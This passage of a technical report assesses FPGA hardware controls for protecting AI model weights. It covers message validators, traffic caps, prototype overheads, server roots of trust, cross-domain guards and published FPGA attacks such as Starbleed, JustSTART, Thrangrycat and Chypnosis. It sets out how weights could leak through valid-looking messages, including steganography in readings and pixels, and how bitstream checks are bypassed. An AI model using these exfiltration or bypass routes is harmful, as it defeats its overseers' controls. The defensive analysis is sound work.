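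The circuits are designed to guard against malicious software on one of the virtual machines, which might try to reach forbidden memory or send a malformed message that triggers a bug in the receiving program. One circuit checks which core is making each memory request and blocks the request if that core lacks permission. It can also divert a forbidden request to a decoy area of memory, so that the request appears to succeed. A second circuit reads each message from the sender's memory and copies it to the receiver's only if it is valid JSON, a common text format for exchanging named values.

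Software converts a formal grammar, a precise list of the format's rules, into tables of permitted steps. A vendor tool then turns these tables and a general parsing program into a circuit, so nobody has to design the parser by hand. The parser is a pushdown automaton, meaning it has a set of states and a stack (a memory in which the last item added is the first removed).

Suppose a cluster reports how busy a GPU is with the message `{"load":72}`. A simplified parser would process it like this:

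| State | Reads | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | `{` | Adds "object" to the stack | Expecting a name |
| Expecting a name | `"` | None | Inside a name |
| Inside a name | `load` | None | Inside a name |
| Inside a name | `"` | None | Expecting a colon |
| Expecting a colon | `:` | None | Expecting a value |
| Expecting a value | `7` | None | Inside a number |
| Inside a number | `2` | None | Inside a number |
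| Inside a number | `}` | Removes "object" from the stack | Finished |

The parser accepts the message because it has finished and the stack is empty. The parser uses the stack to track how many braces are still open when one object contains another, as in `{"gpu":{"load":72}}`.

Suppose the message is `{"load":7x}`. After the 7, the parser is inside a number, so the next character must be another digit, a decimal point, an exponent sign, a space, a comma or a closing brace. The x is none of these, so the parser rejects the message. The link then discards the data and clears its memory, and none of it reaches the receiving program.

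The same kind of parser can also check traffic on a network cable. Dahlstrom, Guzman and colleagues put one in an appliance that stores each message, checks it, and then forwards or drops its packets (*Automatic Construction of Hardware Traffic Validators*). Taylor and Pope (2024) show a guard for such parsers that measures 2 by 1.5 inches and uses about two watts.

### Why a valid message can still carry stolen data

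A grammar check tests only a message's form, so it can pass messages that contain stolen data. JSON allows text of any length, and a thief could write the model's weights as ordinary text in valid messages. An encoding that uses 64 different characters carries six bits of stolen data in each eight-bit character. At that rate, a link running at 10 megabits per second could send out a terabyte in about 12 days.

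A schema is stricter because it also specifies which fields a message may contain and what values they may have. A schema for the example above might allow only one field, "load", with a whole number from 0 to 99. Le Glaunec, Li and Mamouras developed a way to check JSON against a schema while the JSON is still arriving, though their work is not about FPGAs.

Even a GPU load reading such as 72 can carry a hidden message. Choosing one of 100 values encodes about 6.6 bits, so a compromised server that sent one false reading per second could leak a 256-bit key in 39 seconds. Leaking a terabyte this way would take about 38,000 years. The server could also hide data in details that do not affect the meaning, such as an optional space after the colon. A circuit could remove those details by writing a fresh message from the values it had read, much as an active warden rewrites packet headers. But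 it could not verify that the GPU load was really 72 unless it measured the load itself.

A strict format therefore works well alongside a rate cap, because it leaves less room for hidden data in each message.

### What the checks cost

The systems in the table do very different jobs, so the figures are more useful for estimating the overhead of each kind of check than for ranking the designs. The first two counts are also only roughly comparable because Intel's lookup tables differ from AMD's.

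| Prototype | FPGA | Added delay | Lookup tables used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator controller, Wang and colleagues | Intel Agilex 7 | Up to about 6% on a model's replies | 218,600 |
| Job gate, *WADJET* | AMD Zynq-7020 | 10 microseconds per job | 3,965 |
| Network guard, Liao and colleagues | AMD U200, simulated | 56 to 96 nanoseconds per packet | Under 4% of the chip |
| Cloud FPGA protection, Zhao and colleagues | AMD VU9P | From almost nothing to 283% | 1.4% to 11% of the chip |
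| Secure Transfer Link, Cliche and colleagues | AMD Zynq UltraScale+ | Up to 407 microseconds per message | Not reported |

Encryption takes up most of the space in both designs. In the accelerator controller, the circuits that encrypt packets and check their integrity use about 80 percent of the lookup tables, while the filter that selects how to handle each packet uses 5 percent. In the network guard, encryption accounts for at least 85 percent. A device that only filtered addresses and counted bytes could be far smaller.

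Wang and colleagues tested their controller with five accelerators from three manufacturers and language models of up to 83 billion parameters. With Llama-2-7B on an A100, the controller increased total response time by less than 1 percent when the GPU handled one question at a time, and by 5 to 6 percent when it handled 24 or more at once. Wang and colleagues contrast this with the overhead of more than 20 percent that other studies found for the H100's built-in protection, but those studies used a different GPU.

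Without optimisation, answers took roughly eight to ten times as long, largely because the virtual machine and the controller exchanged short messages about each piece of data. Batching these messages removed most of the delay. The test suits the controller, because a model's weights normally stay in the accelerator's memory while it answers, so little data crosses PCIe. In a harder test, where the GPU ran short of memory and had to keep moving data to and from the server, the controller still added less than 2 percent.

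Zhao and colleagues found that their protection slowed circuits more when the circuits moved more data. It barely slowed Bitcoin mining, which needs very little input. A small neural-network accelerator took 3.2 to 3.8 times as long because integrity checks on its weights delayed it. A faster checking circuit reduced this to 2.3 times. In a storage system, switching to that circuit and adding more encryption engines cut the overhead from 298 percent to 20 percent.

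The network guard delays every packet by nearly the same amount, so the relative slowdown is greatest for small ones. Averaged over five packet-processing tasks, the delay more than doubled the processing time for 64-byte packets but added only about 8 percent for 1,024-byte ones. One of the tasks was adding up gradients, the corrections that accelerators exchange during training. Even the largest average delay, 96 nanoseconds, is small compared with the several microseconds that ordinary network software takes. These results come from a simulation, and only the startup and loading steps ran on a real board.

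The job gate adds 0.5 to 1.4 percent to the running time of jobs that last one or two milliseconds. This figure excludes the time the authority needs to approve and deliver a job, which nobody measured. Large GPUs often run much shorter tasks, some lasting a few microseconds, and an extra ten microseconds on each would slow them badly. To avoid this, an operator would have to approve long sequences of tasks together.

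Grammar checking is by far the slowest. The Secure Transfer Link handled about 10 megabits per second with the parser on, at most 28 percent less than without it. That is more than enough for a research enclave capped at one megabit per second. The text alone from the 100,000-GPU public service described earlier would need about 340 such parsers in parallel.

Simple checks on packet headers can run much faster. *LiHA* (2026) describes a circuit that verifies who sent each packet, on an FPGA card with two 100-gigabit ports. The circuit did not reduce the card's bandwidth, and it added about 125 clock cycles of latency, or half a microsecond at 250 megahertz. Building the bitstream took around five hours, so the developers did most of their testing in simulation.

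### What nobody has tested yet

None of these prototypes has run in a large cluster. Wang and colleagues used one controller per accelerator, so a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would need 100,000 controllers and a system to manage their keys and rules. If each controller failed only once a century on average, the cluster would still have nearly three failures a day, and any of them could interrupt a training run. The language-model tests covered only models answering questions. Nobody measured the effect on training across many accelerators, which moves far more data.

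Most of the test equipment is slower than current AI hardware. The accelerator controller ran on PCIe links at about half the speed of a full-width PCIe 5.0 slot, and it does not cover NVLink. Each encryption engine in the network guard processes 32 gigabits per second, which is enough for a 25-gigabit port, but a 400-gigabit port would need 13 engines in each direction. The edge of a cluster is a more realistic target, because several cards like the one in *LiHA* could share the outgoing traffic of the 100,000-GPU service that Cankaya and colleagues describe.

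The tests were also short. Cliche and colleagues repeated each measurement ten times. The 21,000 jobs that passed through the job gate probably took the accelerator less than a minute in total to compute. A device in a data centre would have to work for years, through power cuts, key changes, updates and occasional bit flips in the FPGA's memory.

The biggest gap is that none of the papers describes an independent team trying to break into a working prototype, even though an AI company would rely on such a device to stop professional hackers working for a state. The attacks on the job gate were the author's own, and the gate's design files are not public. Cliche and colleagues used only valid JSON in their speed tests and report no results for malformed messages. Zhao and colleagues published their code, so outsiders can at least examine it.

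## The record of FPGAs already used as security controls

FPGAs have done security work outside the laboratory for more than a decade. Small ones check servers' firmware, larger ones filter network traffic in Microsoft's cloud, and others guard the links between classified government networks. These years of use provide evidence that short laboratory tests don't, such as how often the chips fail and how operators update them.

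### Roots of trust in servers

A server's startup code and the firmware of its small management processor, the BMC, sit in flash memory chips on the motherboard, where an intruder could rewrite them. Intel offers a defence called Platform Firmware Resilience on servers with its third-generation Xeon processors. It uses a small FPGA, the MAX 10, as a root of trust, the component that the other security checks rely on to work correctly. The MAX 10 stores its configuration inside the chip, so an attacker cannot change it by rewriting a separate flash chip. Researchers used that method to change the configuration of a root of trust in Cisco's routers.

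A root of trust of this kind takes control before the processors can run any instructions:

1. The FPGA holds the main processor and the BMC in reset by keeping a wire to each at a fixed voltage.
2. It reads the firmware from flash, hashes it and checks the manufacturer's signature.
3. If the signature is valid, it releases the reset wires and the machine starts.
4. If not, it copies a known-good image from a protected area of flash over the damaged one.

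Valid firmware can still hang, so the BMC also has to report its startup progress to the FPGA. Intel warns in its release notes that the BMC sends no such reports during one kind of forced update, so the FPGA begins recovery after 25 minutes.

Once the server is running, the FPGA filters commands on the bus to the flash chips. Each command starts with a one-byte code, so the filter can be simple. The table lists some common codes in hexadecimal and how a filter might treat them.

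| Code | Usual effect on the flash chip | Possible rule |
|---|---|---|
| 03 | Reads data | Allow |
| 02 | Writes data | Allow only in areas for settings and pending updates |
| 20 | Erases a small block | Allow only in the same areas |
| C7 | Erases the whole chip | Block |
| 01 | Changes chip settings, including write protection | Block unless the server needs it |

The FPGA can block a command by releasing the wire that selects the flash chip before the command is complete, which makes the chip discard it. A similar filter covers the management bus, a slow link to parts such as power supplies and voltage regulators. A compromised BMC could use that bus to send a damaging voltage setting. The FPGA checks each command against a list of those allowed for the receiving device and passes on only the ones that match.

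These lists need maintenance. One release described by Intel revised the rules for four flash commands. Another fixed a fault that caused the system to record a successful update after a failed attempt to install an older version. Intel could correct such mistakes on servers already in use because the root of trust was an FPGA, but the release notes also show that a small, specialised design can contain them. The design includes a small processor inside the FPGA, so Intel changed program files as well as circuit files. Because that processor runs instructions that could be attacked, the design lacks the full advantage of a circuit that runs none.

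Official guidance describes the work of securing firmware without requiring an FPGA to do it. NIST's firmware resiliency guidelines, SP 800-193, cover protecting firmware from unauthorised changes, detecting any that occur and recovering from them. The Open Compute Project, through which companies share data-centre hardware designs, sets similar requirements for every device in a server. According to its *OCP Security Announces Version 1.0 Specs for Root of Trust*, each network card or disk first needs its own root of trust to verify its firmware.

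Chips other than FPGAs can do the same work. Microsoft's Project Cerberus uses a microcontroller to intercept the host's access to flash, and the security chip in Google's *A Vendor-Agnostic Root of Trust for Measurement* also sits between the host and its flash. OpenPRoT, an open-source project for root-of-trust firmware, prefers chips with open designs. According to *Other Platform Firmware Resiliency (PFR) Implementations*, many customers add an FPGA or a simpler programmable chip because protection built into the main processor covers too little of the machine.

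Lattice, an American maker of small FPGAs, wants to extend their role in AI data centres. Its article *Closing the Secure Control Gap in AI Datacenters with FPGAs* (2026) recommends using them to monitor hundreds of sensors at once, respond within microseconds and verify firmware. Lattice has a commercial interest in this recommendation, and the article gives no measurements or named customers to support its claims. The proposed FPGAs would sit outside the main data path, so they could shut down an overheating server but could not cap or inspect its network traffic.

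Lattice's argument about encryption is stronger, because an operator can load a new cryptographic algorithm into an FPGA without replacing the chip. This is useful because a large quantum computer could break many of today's signatures and key exchanges, and Executive Order 14409 requires the US government's high-value systems to use ML-KEM, a quantum-resistant way to agree on keys, by the end of 2030. However, the circuit that checks the FPGA's own bitstream is usually fixed, so a buyer should make sure it will also resist a quantum attack.

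### Microsoft's FPGA network cards

*Azure Accelerated Networking* (Firestone, Putnam and colleagues, 2018) describes a much larger deployment on faster links. Microsoft began putting an FPGA in every new server in its Azure cloud in late 2015, and had them in more than a million servers by 2018. The FPGA sits between the server's network card and the switch at the top of the rack, so it can filter everything the server sends or receives over that connection. An AI facility would want the same position for a control that does not rely on the server being trustworthy.

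Microsoft's main motive was to save money. Azure rents out virtual machines, and software on each server has to enforce rules about which machines may communicate and how much bandwidth they may use. As networks became faster, this software took up processor cores that Microsoft could have rented to customers.

An ASIC would have been faster, but it would have taken one or two years to arrive and then had to last for five, so its designers would have had to predict about seven years of changes to Azure's networking rules. Network cards with many small processors were easier to program, but often added delays of ten microseconds or more and would not scale well to higher speeds.

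When a virtual machine opens a connection, the FPGA has no rule for it, so it sends the first packet to software on the host. The software checks all the customer's rules and writes one combined entry into the FPGA's table that identifies the connection and gives the action to take, such as dropping its packets or changing their addresses and forwarding them. The FPGA then handles the remaining packets itself and can limit the rate of each connection. Its table holds 2,048 connections on the chip and about a million in separate memory.

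The design added less than a microsecond of delay and used about a third of the logic on the first model's FPGA. A single connection could reach 31 gigabits per second, compared with about 5 when the host did the work. The whole card drew 17 to 19 watts. Failure rates were low, and memory chips failed more often than any other part. This is good evidence that FPGAs can filter traffic reliably on a very large scale.

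This record is weaker evidence that FPGAs can resist a compromised server. The software that controls Azure's FPGAs runs in the hypervisor, the program that manages the virtual machines. The FPGA can therefore stop one customer from interfering with another, but an intruder who takes over the hypervisor can rewrite the FPGA's table of rules. A company that doesn't trust its servers would need to set the rules from a separate machine or through a physical port.

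When Microsoft updates an FPGA, it turns off hardware acceleration and sends traffic through the host's software, which keeps customers' connections open. In an AI facility, this would return control of the traffic to the host that the FPGA was there to restrain, so the facility would need a different way to install updates. It could use a second FPGA during updates or accept a short interruption.

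Microsoft also tested its circuits much as a company tests ordinary software, by releasing them gradually and correcting them often. Firestone and colleagues argue that a few minutes of live traffic covers far more situations than typical circuit simulations. Live traffic helps engineers find faults that customers might trigger by accident. But an attacker looks for packets that customers would almost never send, so a security control needs more testing and formal analysis before anyone relies on it.

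These results are for Azure's older cards. In November 2024 Microsoft announced Azure Boost DPU, a processor designed in-house for networking, storage and security, so the million-server figure is weak evidence of how many current servers use FPGAs. *Facilitating FPGA Prototyping with Hardware OS Primitives* (Lim, 2025) still describes Microsoft and Amazon as having FPGAs throughout their data centres, though Amazon's uses include video encoding and database queries rather than security.

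A smaller company would find Azure's approach difficult to copy. Fewer than five FPGA developers usually worked on the project at one time, but they built on several years of earlier work at Microsoft. Firestone and colleagues expected the approach to suit only large cloud companies until better tools became available. Seven years later, Lim compared FPGA development to "being handed a CPU with the BIOS and bootloader, and little else", meaning a processor with startup code but no operating system. A rate limiter avoids much of that work because it doesn't need a table of a million connections, but its developers still have to make the network ports, clocks and memory work together.

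### Nitro and BlueField

Cloud companies can also enforce policy outside the host without designing an FPGA circuit. Amazon's Nitro cards handle its servers' networking and storage using chips that Amazon designs. A separate Nitro security chip controls access to the firmware. Because the network rules are on the cards, a customer who rents an entire machine can run any operating system on it but can't change the rules.

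NVIDIA sells a similar arrangement to other operators. Cloud companies already use its BlueField DPUs to control the traffic between users and AI clusters. BlueField Astra, which NVIDIA announced in January 2026, extends this control to the network that joins GPU servers. Astra is part of the Vera Rubin NVL72 rack.

In earlier systems, software on the host configured the network cards used for GPU traffic. Astra connects those cards directly to the DPU. The operator sends rules to the DPU through a separate management port, the DPU passes them to the cards, and the cards enforce them in hardware. The customer's software can send data through the cards but cannot configure them. NVIDIA says this is the first time a DPU has controlled all network traffic entering or leaving a compute node. NVLink traffic between GPUs inside the rack does not pass through these cards, so Astra cannot control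 it, and neither could an FPGA on the network ports.

BlueField can also use information that a device on the cable lacks. NVIDIA describes a tool called DOCA SNAP that makes network storage look like a local disk, so that requests to open files go through the DPU. DOCA Vault then allows or blocks each request. Another tool, DOCA Argus, reads the host's memory to identify which program made the request and passes that information to Vault. A policy could allow only one program on the server, the one that runs a model, to read the model's weights.

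NVIDIA expects these checks to keep working after an intruder takes over the operating system. That expectation seems safe for rules based only on network addresses, but less safe for rules that depend on the host's memory. The intruder might make a malicious program look like the approved one, or take over the approved program after it has opened the weights. Petrie and Aarne raised a similar concern about reading an accelerator's memory.

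Most AI companies would find a DPU easier to adopt. It comes with the rack, filters traffic at up to 800 gigabits per second and receives updates from its manufacturer. It can also control traffic between machines, which an FPGA at the cluster's edge cannot. With one DPU in each four-GPU compute tray, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have 25,000 DPUs, and designing an FPGA alternative to replace them all would be a major project.

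An FPGA makes more sense than a DPU where the rule is simple and a failure would be very serious. A DPU runs an operating system, network software and several security services, and a bug in any of them could let an attacker take control. NVIDIA would supply the GPUs, network cards and DPUs, so a stolen signing key or malicious update could affect several layers at once. Kerravala (2026), in *Nvidia built the AI factory*, points out that researchers have already found a critical flaw in NVIDIA's widely used Container Toolkit that let programs escape their isolation.

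DPUs and FPGAs would work well together, with DPUs separating machines inside the cluster and a few FPGAs capping the traffic on its outer cables. The 100,000-GPU public service described earlier sends out at most 320 gigabits per second, which four 100-gigabit links could carry. An intruder who took control of every DPU still could not raise the FPGAs' traffic cap, as long as the DPUs could not reconfigure the FPGAs.

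### The hardsec argument

Military and intelligence agencies have to pass some data between networks with different levels of secrecy. They use cross-domain solutions, which block all data by default and allow only what conforms to a security policy, according to the Australian government's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC). Some of these solutions use one-way links, like those RAND based its proposed facility on. Others contain a guard that checks each message.

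Hardsec, short for hardware security, is the practice of performing these checks in fixed logic. A software guard runs on a general-purpose processor, so an attacker who finds a bug may be able to run a new program on it, turn off the checks, and attack the protected network from it. A circuit with no processor can't be taken over this way, though a design mistake could still let a bad message through.

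Several companies sell products based on this argument. Everfox's *Implementing the UK National Cyber Security Centre Principles for Cross Domain Solutions* (2024) describes a guard that works entirely in hardware logic, which the company says no software vulnerability can undermine. Owl Cyber Defense's *Minimizing Risk with FPGAs and Hardware-Based Security* makes the stronger claim that a properly designed filter will keep malicious content from ever reaching a vulnerable processor. This is true only if the filter's rules are complete, which is difficult to ensure for anything more complicated than a short command.

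Complicated files are the main practical obstacle. A PDF can contain fonts, pictures and programs, and a circuit that checked all of them would be large and hard to audit. Tutin, writing for the security company Glasswall, concedes that relying on hardware alone can limit the kinds of data a guard can process. To get around this, software usually converts the file into a simpler format, and an FPGA then checks the result.

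BAE Systems' *Cross Domain Hardware Portfolio* explains how the company divides the work. Suppose someone sends a malicious picture to a secret network:

1. Software on the less secret side converts the picture into a simple list of pixels.
2. An FPGA checks that the list has the permitted format and passes it in one direction only.
3. Software on the secret side rebuilds an ordinary picture from the pixels.

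The malicious picture might take over the conversion software, but that software still has to send its output through the FPGA. The compromised software can get a false picture through, but not a file that breaks the format. BAE Systems assumes that attackers have compromised the software on both sides, so the system's security depends on the verifier.

BAE says that it has worked on hardware guards since 2008 and has five gateways in service, protecting networks up to Top Secret. It advertises one of its transfer gateways as handling up to 25 gigabits per second on each processing blade, or 100 gigabits per second in a full chassis. The JSON checker built by Cliche and colleagues handled about 10 megabits per second. BAE's brochure does not specify how much checking the gateway does at the advertised speeds, but one blade might have enough capacity for the 3.4 gigabits per second of bare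 text from the 100,000-GPU service.

### From secret documents to model weights

Guards are better at blocking malware than at stopping stolen data from getting out. If compromised software on the secret side converts an outgoing picture into pixels, it can hide data in them, and the picture would still pass the FPGA's format checks. A high-definition frame has about two million pixels with three colour values each. Changing the lowest bit of every value would be almost invisible and could hide about 780 kilobytes, so 1.3 million pictures could carry a terabyte of weights.

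BAE's gateway therefore has another control for exports. A separate release authority checks, labels and digitally signs each item, and the hardware verifies the signature and label before letting the item out. An AI company could use this method for research results by having staff review and sign each result on a separate machine, then send it through an FPGA that rejects unsigned files. This would protect against a compromised research server, as long as the intruder could not reach the signing key or fool the reviewers. The method would be far too slow for a public service that writes millions of answers a day, unless software did the signing.

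The gateway can also wrap data it cannot verify and deliver it unopened. This can help an organisation receive suspicious files safely, but it would be dangerous on an outgoing line from a Weight Enclave, because the wrapped data could contain the weights. An operator who bought such a gateway would need to disable wrapping for outgoing data.

Government guidance supports strict separation more clearly than it supports FPGAs. The Australian centre allows either hardware or software to enforce the policy, as long as data cannot bypass it. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) says in *Cross domain approach and architecture* (2026) that a single appliance between two networks cannot eliminate the risk, and it advises organisations to design controls for the whole route that data takes. Digital Watch's *NCSC publishes new cross-domain architecture guidance* reports that the NCSC is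 also phasing out its older design patterns for importing and exporting data.

The British guidance applies to any organisation that expects targeted attacks using unknown software flaws and would suffer great harm from a breach, a description that fits a frontier AI company well. In January 2026, NCSC (2026) also issued advice with American, Australian and other agencies on protecting industrial equipment. According to *Groundbreaking OT Security Guidance* by Waterfall Security, which sells one-way hardware controls, the advice recommends such controls. A one-way link suits a power station sending out sensor readings, but it would not let remote users converse with a model.

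NSA's *DoD Microelectronics* (2024) gives the US Department of Defense best practices for assuring the FPGAs it uses. These practices complement the hardsec argument, because a simple circuit offers little protection if someone has tampered with the chip.

Outsiders have little evidence for judging how secure these guards are. Daughety, Pendleton and colleagues complain in *vCDS* that the specifications and test results of existing cross-domain products are not open to independent checking. Long government use shows that agencies consider the products good enough, but it doesn't show how many attacks the products have stopped or failed to stop. BAE's newest platform was still undergoing British and American evaluations when the company published its brochure.

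Daughety and colleagues propose a software guard built on seL4, a small operating-system kernel mathematically proven to follow its specification. The proof would make it much harder for an intruder to escape from one part of the system into another, and the guard could run in a cloud without special hardware. However, the proof does not cover the program that checks messages, so an attacker who exploited a bug in that program could still turn off its checks. An FPGA verifier has no program to take over, which makes it the safer choice for a fixed, simple message format.

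### Adoption by AI companies

It is unclear whether any AI laboratory has put a custom FPGA control layer around its frontier models. Anthropic has not disclosed what equipment enforces its outbound limits. OpenAI describes its outermost barrier as a network and cloud boundary, which an operator could build in many ways. OpenAI has trained models on Azure, so some of them probably ran on servers with Microsoft's FPGA cards, but Microsoft designed those cards for general cloud networking.

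Suppliers are now releasing hardware controls made for AI. In September 2026 NVIDIA launched the Open Agent Safety Platform, which Kerravala describes as combining software that governs AI agents with a hardware watchdog called Sentry. Given this platform and Astra, many AI companies seem likely to get their first hardware controls as part of NVIDIA's systems. A company that wants an FPGA layer that it controls itself will probably have to commission one.

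## Attack studies of FPGAs

A company that commissions its own FPGA layer also has to protect the FPGA. An intruder who can load a different circuit can load one without the rate cap. Researchers have broken the protections on several popular FPGA families. In 2019, researchers also defeated an FPGA that Cisco used to check its routers' startup code.

### What encryption and authentication protect

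Anyone who can access the flash memory that holds an FPGA's bitstream may be able to copy or replace the file. Manufacturers offer encryption, which stops a thief from copying the design or searching it for keys, and authentication, which lets the FPGA reject a bitstream that someone has altered or substituted.

Authentication matters more than secrecy when an FPGA acts as a guard. A rate limiter contains few secrets, and its owner might even publish the design so that outsiders can audit it. But it gives no protection if an intruder can replace its circuit with one that has no limit.

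On AMD's UltraScale and UltraScale+ chips, the owner sets these protections partly by burning fuses, one-time switches inside the chip. Some fuses hold a fingerprint of the owner's public signing key. The decryption key can be stored in fuses or in a small battery-powered memory. Two more fuses make the chip reject any bitstream that is unencrypted or lacks a valid signature.

The configuration engine, a fixed part of the chip, does the checking and loads the circuit onto the FPGA. The owner can change the circuit but not the engine, so a design mistake in the engine lasts as long as the chip.

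### Starbleed

In *The Unpatchable Silicon* (2020), Ender, Moradi and Paar reported such a mistake in the 7-Series from Xilinx, now part of AMD, and named the attack Starbleed. The attacker needs the encrypted bitstream and access to a configuration port, such as the JTAG connector that engineers use for testing and programming. If a networked controller loads the FPGA, an attacker who takes over the controller can reach the port remotely.

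Ender and colleagues completely broke the encryption and authentication of designs on Xilinx's 7-Series FPGAs. They could decrypt a design and produce an altered one that the chip accepted as genuine. Decryption took 3 hours and 42 minutes on one mid-range chip, and they estimated about ten hours for the largest. The older Virtex-6 family was also vulnerable, although the recovered designs had gaps. Xilinx confirmed the flaw a day after receiving the report and agreed that it could not be fixed without changing the silicon.

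Electronic Design's *Starbleed FPGA Hacks Aren't as Bad as You Think* (2020) argued that the press had exaggerated the danger. The argument is reasonable for an FPGA that sits in a locked cabinet with nothing connected to its configuration port, but less reassuring for an FPGA card in a server, since many such cards accept bitstreams from the server itself.

Starbleed did not work on the newer UltraScale chips, which Xilinx had given stronger checks. A later paper from the same research group, *A Cautionary Note on Protecting Xilinx UltraScale Bitstream Encryption and Authentication Engine*, describes four attacks, including a version of Starbleed, that work on UltraScale chips if the owner does not use the recommended settings.

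### The authentication bypass on UltraScale

In *JustSTART*, Ender, Hahn and colleagues (2024) reported a flaw that is more serious for a guard. An attacker who can change the stored bitstream, or load one through a configuration port, can make UltraScale and UltraScale+ chips run a bitstream with an invalid signature, even if the fuse that requires a signature has been burned. The attack breaks authentication but not encryption, and the researchers' attempts to extend it to encrypted designs failed.

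Owners can't patch the chips, so AMD tells them in its *Design Advisory for UltraScale/UltraScale+ FPGA Series* (2024) to protect them by burning the fuse that makes the chip accept only encrypted bitstreams. Signatures protect against Starbleed-type attacks, so Ender and colleagues conclude that owners need to enforce both encryption and signatures.

An operator of a guard could easily miss this advice. An operator who publishes the guard's design has no obvious reason to encrypt it, and Ender and colleagues note that a US Department of Defense report recommended only authentication to stop someone from swapping a bitstream. But a published design can still be encrypted. According to AMD, the key needs no special handling if the design is not confidential, so an auditor could have a copy of the key.

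The flaw was also fairly easy to find. Automated tests on an ordinary development board exposed it in a 17-hour run, without inside knowledge of the chip. Other tests crashed the FPGA so badly that only a power cycle restored it. The state attackers considered in the SL5 draft could search much longer and would have no reason to publish the results.

### The disputed backdoor of 2012

*Breakthrough silicon scanning discovers backdoor in military chip* (Skorobogatov and Woods, 2012) reports a deliberate backdoor in the ProASIC3, an FPGA made by the American company Microsemi and used in some military systems. According to the paper, the backdoor is in the silicon itself, so a firmware update cannot remove it. The electronics news site Evertiq reported that an attacker would need physical access to the chip but could extract the design despite its encryption. The backdoor also allowed someone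 to rewrite supposedly secure memory, according to Scientific American's *A Hacker-Ready Chip*.

Microsemi said it could neither confirm nor deny the findings. According to New Electronics' *Microsemi reacts to ProASIC3 FPGA backdoor claim*, the company said that no designed feature let anyone bypass a user's security, and that an internal test mode required a passcode from the customer. The researchers said they had recovered a secret key that opened this mode.

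A draft of the paper had leaked in May 2012, and bloggers claimed it proved that Chinese manufacturers were planting backdoors. Skorobogatov's *Latest news on my Hardware Security Research* describes this as rumour. The evidence that anyone deliberately added a backdoor is weak, since engineers routinely build test modes into chips. Ender, Moradi and Paar later called the problem a bug that might be a backdoor. Intent matters less to an operator, because a test mode with a recoverable key defeats the chip's protection either way.

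### Thrangrycat

The closest precedent for an attack on an AI cluster's guard is Thrangrycat, which *Defeating Cisco Trust Anchor* (Kataria, Housley et al., 2019) demonstrated on a Cisco ASR 1001-X router. An FPGA in the router, called the Trust Anchor module, checked the startup code and reset the main processor if the code was not genuine. Like a guard on an AI server, it was supposed to catch an intruder who already controlled the machine's software.

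The attack required administrator rights on the router's operating system. Kataria and colleagues also found a flaw that let a remote user with a login obtain those rights, so an attacker could carry out the whole attack without physical access to the router. The attacker could then bypass the startup check completely, install malicious software that survived a restart, and block later updates to the FPGA.

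The router's operating system could write to the memory that held the FPGA's bitstream, and nothing checked whether a new bitstream came from Cisco. The router could therefore reprogram the FPGA that was meant to protect it. Kataria and colleagues replaced the bitstream without working out the logic of Cisco's circuit, so keeping a design secret would be a poor defence.

Cisco (2019) acknowledged that an attacker could tamper with the startup check, or leave the router unusable until someone replaced the hardware. It promised software updates but offered no workaround. However, Tenable's *Thrangrycat* notes that Cisco publicly disputed that the flaw affected the Trust Anchor. The updates took months, and Bournemouth University's *Cisco Starts Patching Firmware Bug; Millions of Devices Still Vulnerable* reports that some products would remain unpatched until November 2019. Kataria and colleagues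 thought a proper fix would need new hardware, because the FPGA could not authenticate its own bitstream.

Thrangrycat shows a limit of the hardsec argument that a circuit with no processor gives an attacker no program to take over. The argument holds for traffic passing through the circuit, but it does not cover how the circuit is loaded onto the chip. An AI company could avoid Cisco's mistake fairly easily by ensuring that the guarded servers cannot access the loading path.

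### Physical attacks of 2025 and 2026

*Toward Secure AI at the Edge* (Oesch, Weber et al., 2026), a survey from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, recommends judging the security of each FPGA family separately instead of assuming that a platform is secure. It covers AI in drones, sensors and medical devices, which attackers can capture more easily than data-centre equipment. It also warns that encrypting the bitstream does not protect model weights that the FPGA loads from other memory.

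*Chypnosis* (2025), by Mitard, Monfared and colleagues, is the most important recent attack on FPGAs' own defences. Many security chips have sensors that erase secrets when someone interferes with the power or clock, and *Chypnosis* shows how to extract data without setting them off. Ruhr University Bochum's *IT security researchers uncover new security vulnerability FPGA chips* (2025) reports that the team also bypassed the alarm system of OpenTitan, an open-source root of trust, when it ran on an FPGA.

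AMD has published notices on three other physical attacks: *Design Advisory for 7 Series, UltraScale/UltraScale+ Stacked Silicon Interconnect (SSIT) Devices* (2025), *Optical Probing of Readback CRC Bus* (2026), and *Optical Side-Channel Probing of the Internal Configuration Access Port (ICAP)* (2026). All four attacks require physical possession of the device, and the three in AMD's notices also require opening the chip or its package.

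| First published | Chips | What the attacker obtains | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AMD Artix-7 and Microchip PolarFire SoC | Data in the chip's registers and memory, including keys | Extra monitoring logic in the owner's circuit |
| July 2025 | AMD 7-Series, UltraScale and UltraScale+ parts made of several joined chips | The unencrypted design | A mitigation that AMD believes is effective |
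| February 2026 | AMD 7-Series | The complete design, but not data that changes as it runs | Physical security |
| September 2026 | AMD Artix-7, and in principle other 7-Series and Zynq-7000 chips | Parts of a design that the FPGA decrypts and reloads while running | Physical security and tamper-resistant enclosures |

The September result weakens one proposed defense against Starbleed. Ender, Moradi and Paar had suggested putting the decryption circuit in the FPGA's programmable logic, where the owner could repair it, but on these older chips that arrangement is vulnerable to the new attack.

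AMD's *Undervoltage-based Static Side-channel Attacks (“Chypnosis”) on FPGAs* listed most of the company's newer FPGA families, including UltraScale+ and Versal, as still under investigation in December 2025. Microchip's *Chypnosis* (2025) confirms that the problem also affects a second manufacturer's FPGAs. On the optical attacks, AMD says that 7-Series security was not designed to withstand physical access to the silicon.

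How much these attacks matter depends on who owns the building. In a company's own facility, a thief would have to get past the guards and escorts, remove a working device and take it to a laboratory before anyone investigated why its link had gone down. Under a treaty, the suspected cheat is the operator, who has constant access to the device and can practise on identical chips bought from a distributor. Much of the protection would then depend on the Secure Enclosure that Petrie and Aarne propose.

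An attacker can also get hold of a device before it is delivered. Semiconductor Engineering's *An End to End Bitstream Tamper Attack Against Flip Chip FPGAs* describes how researchers used laboratory equipment to read an FPGA's keys and then altered its bitstream. They present this as evidence that supply-chain tampering is feasible.

### Power and electromagnetic leakage

A running chip's power use and electromagnetic emissions vary slightly with the data it processes. An attacker who measures these variations many times can sometimes work out a secret key. Researchers recovered bitstream keys this way from Xilinx chips in 2011 and from chips by Altera, another large manufacturer, in 2014. Manufacturers have since improved the protection of their configuration engines, but the owner is responsible for leakage from the circuit that runs after configuration.

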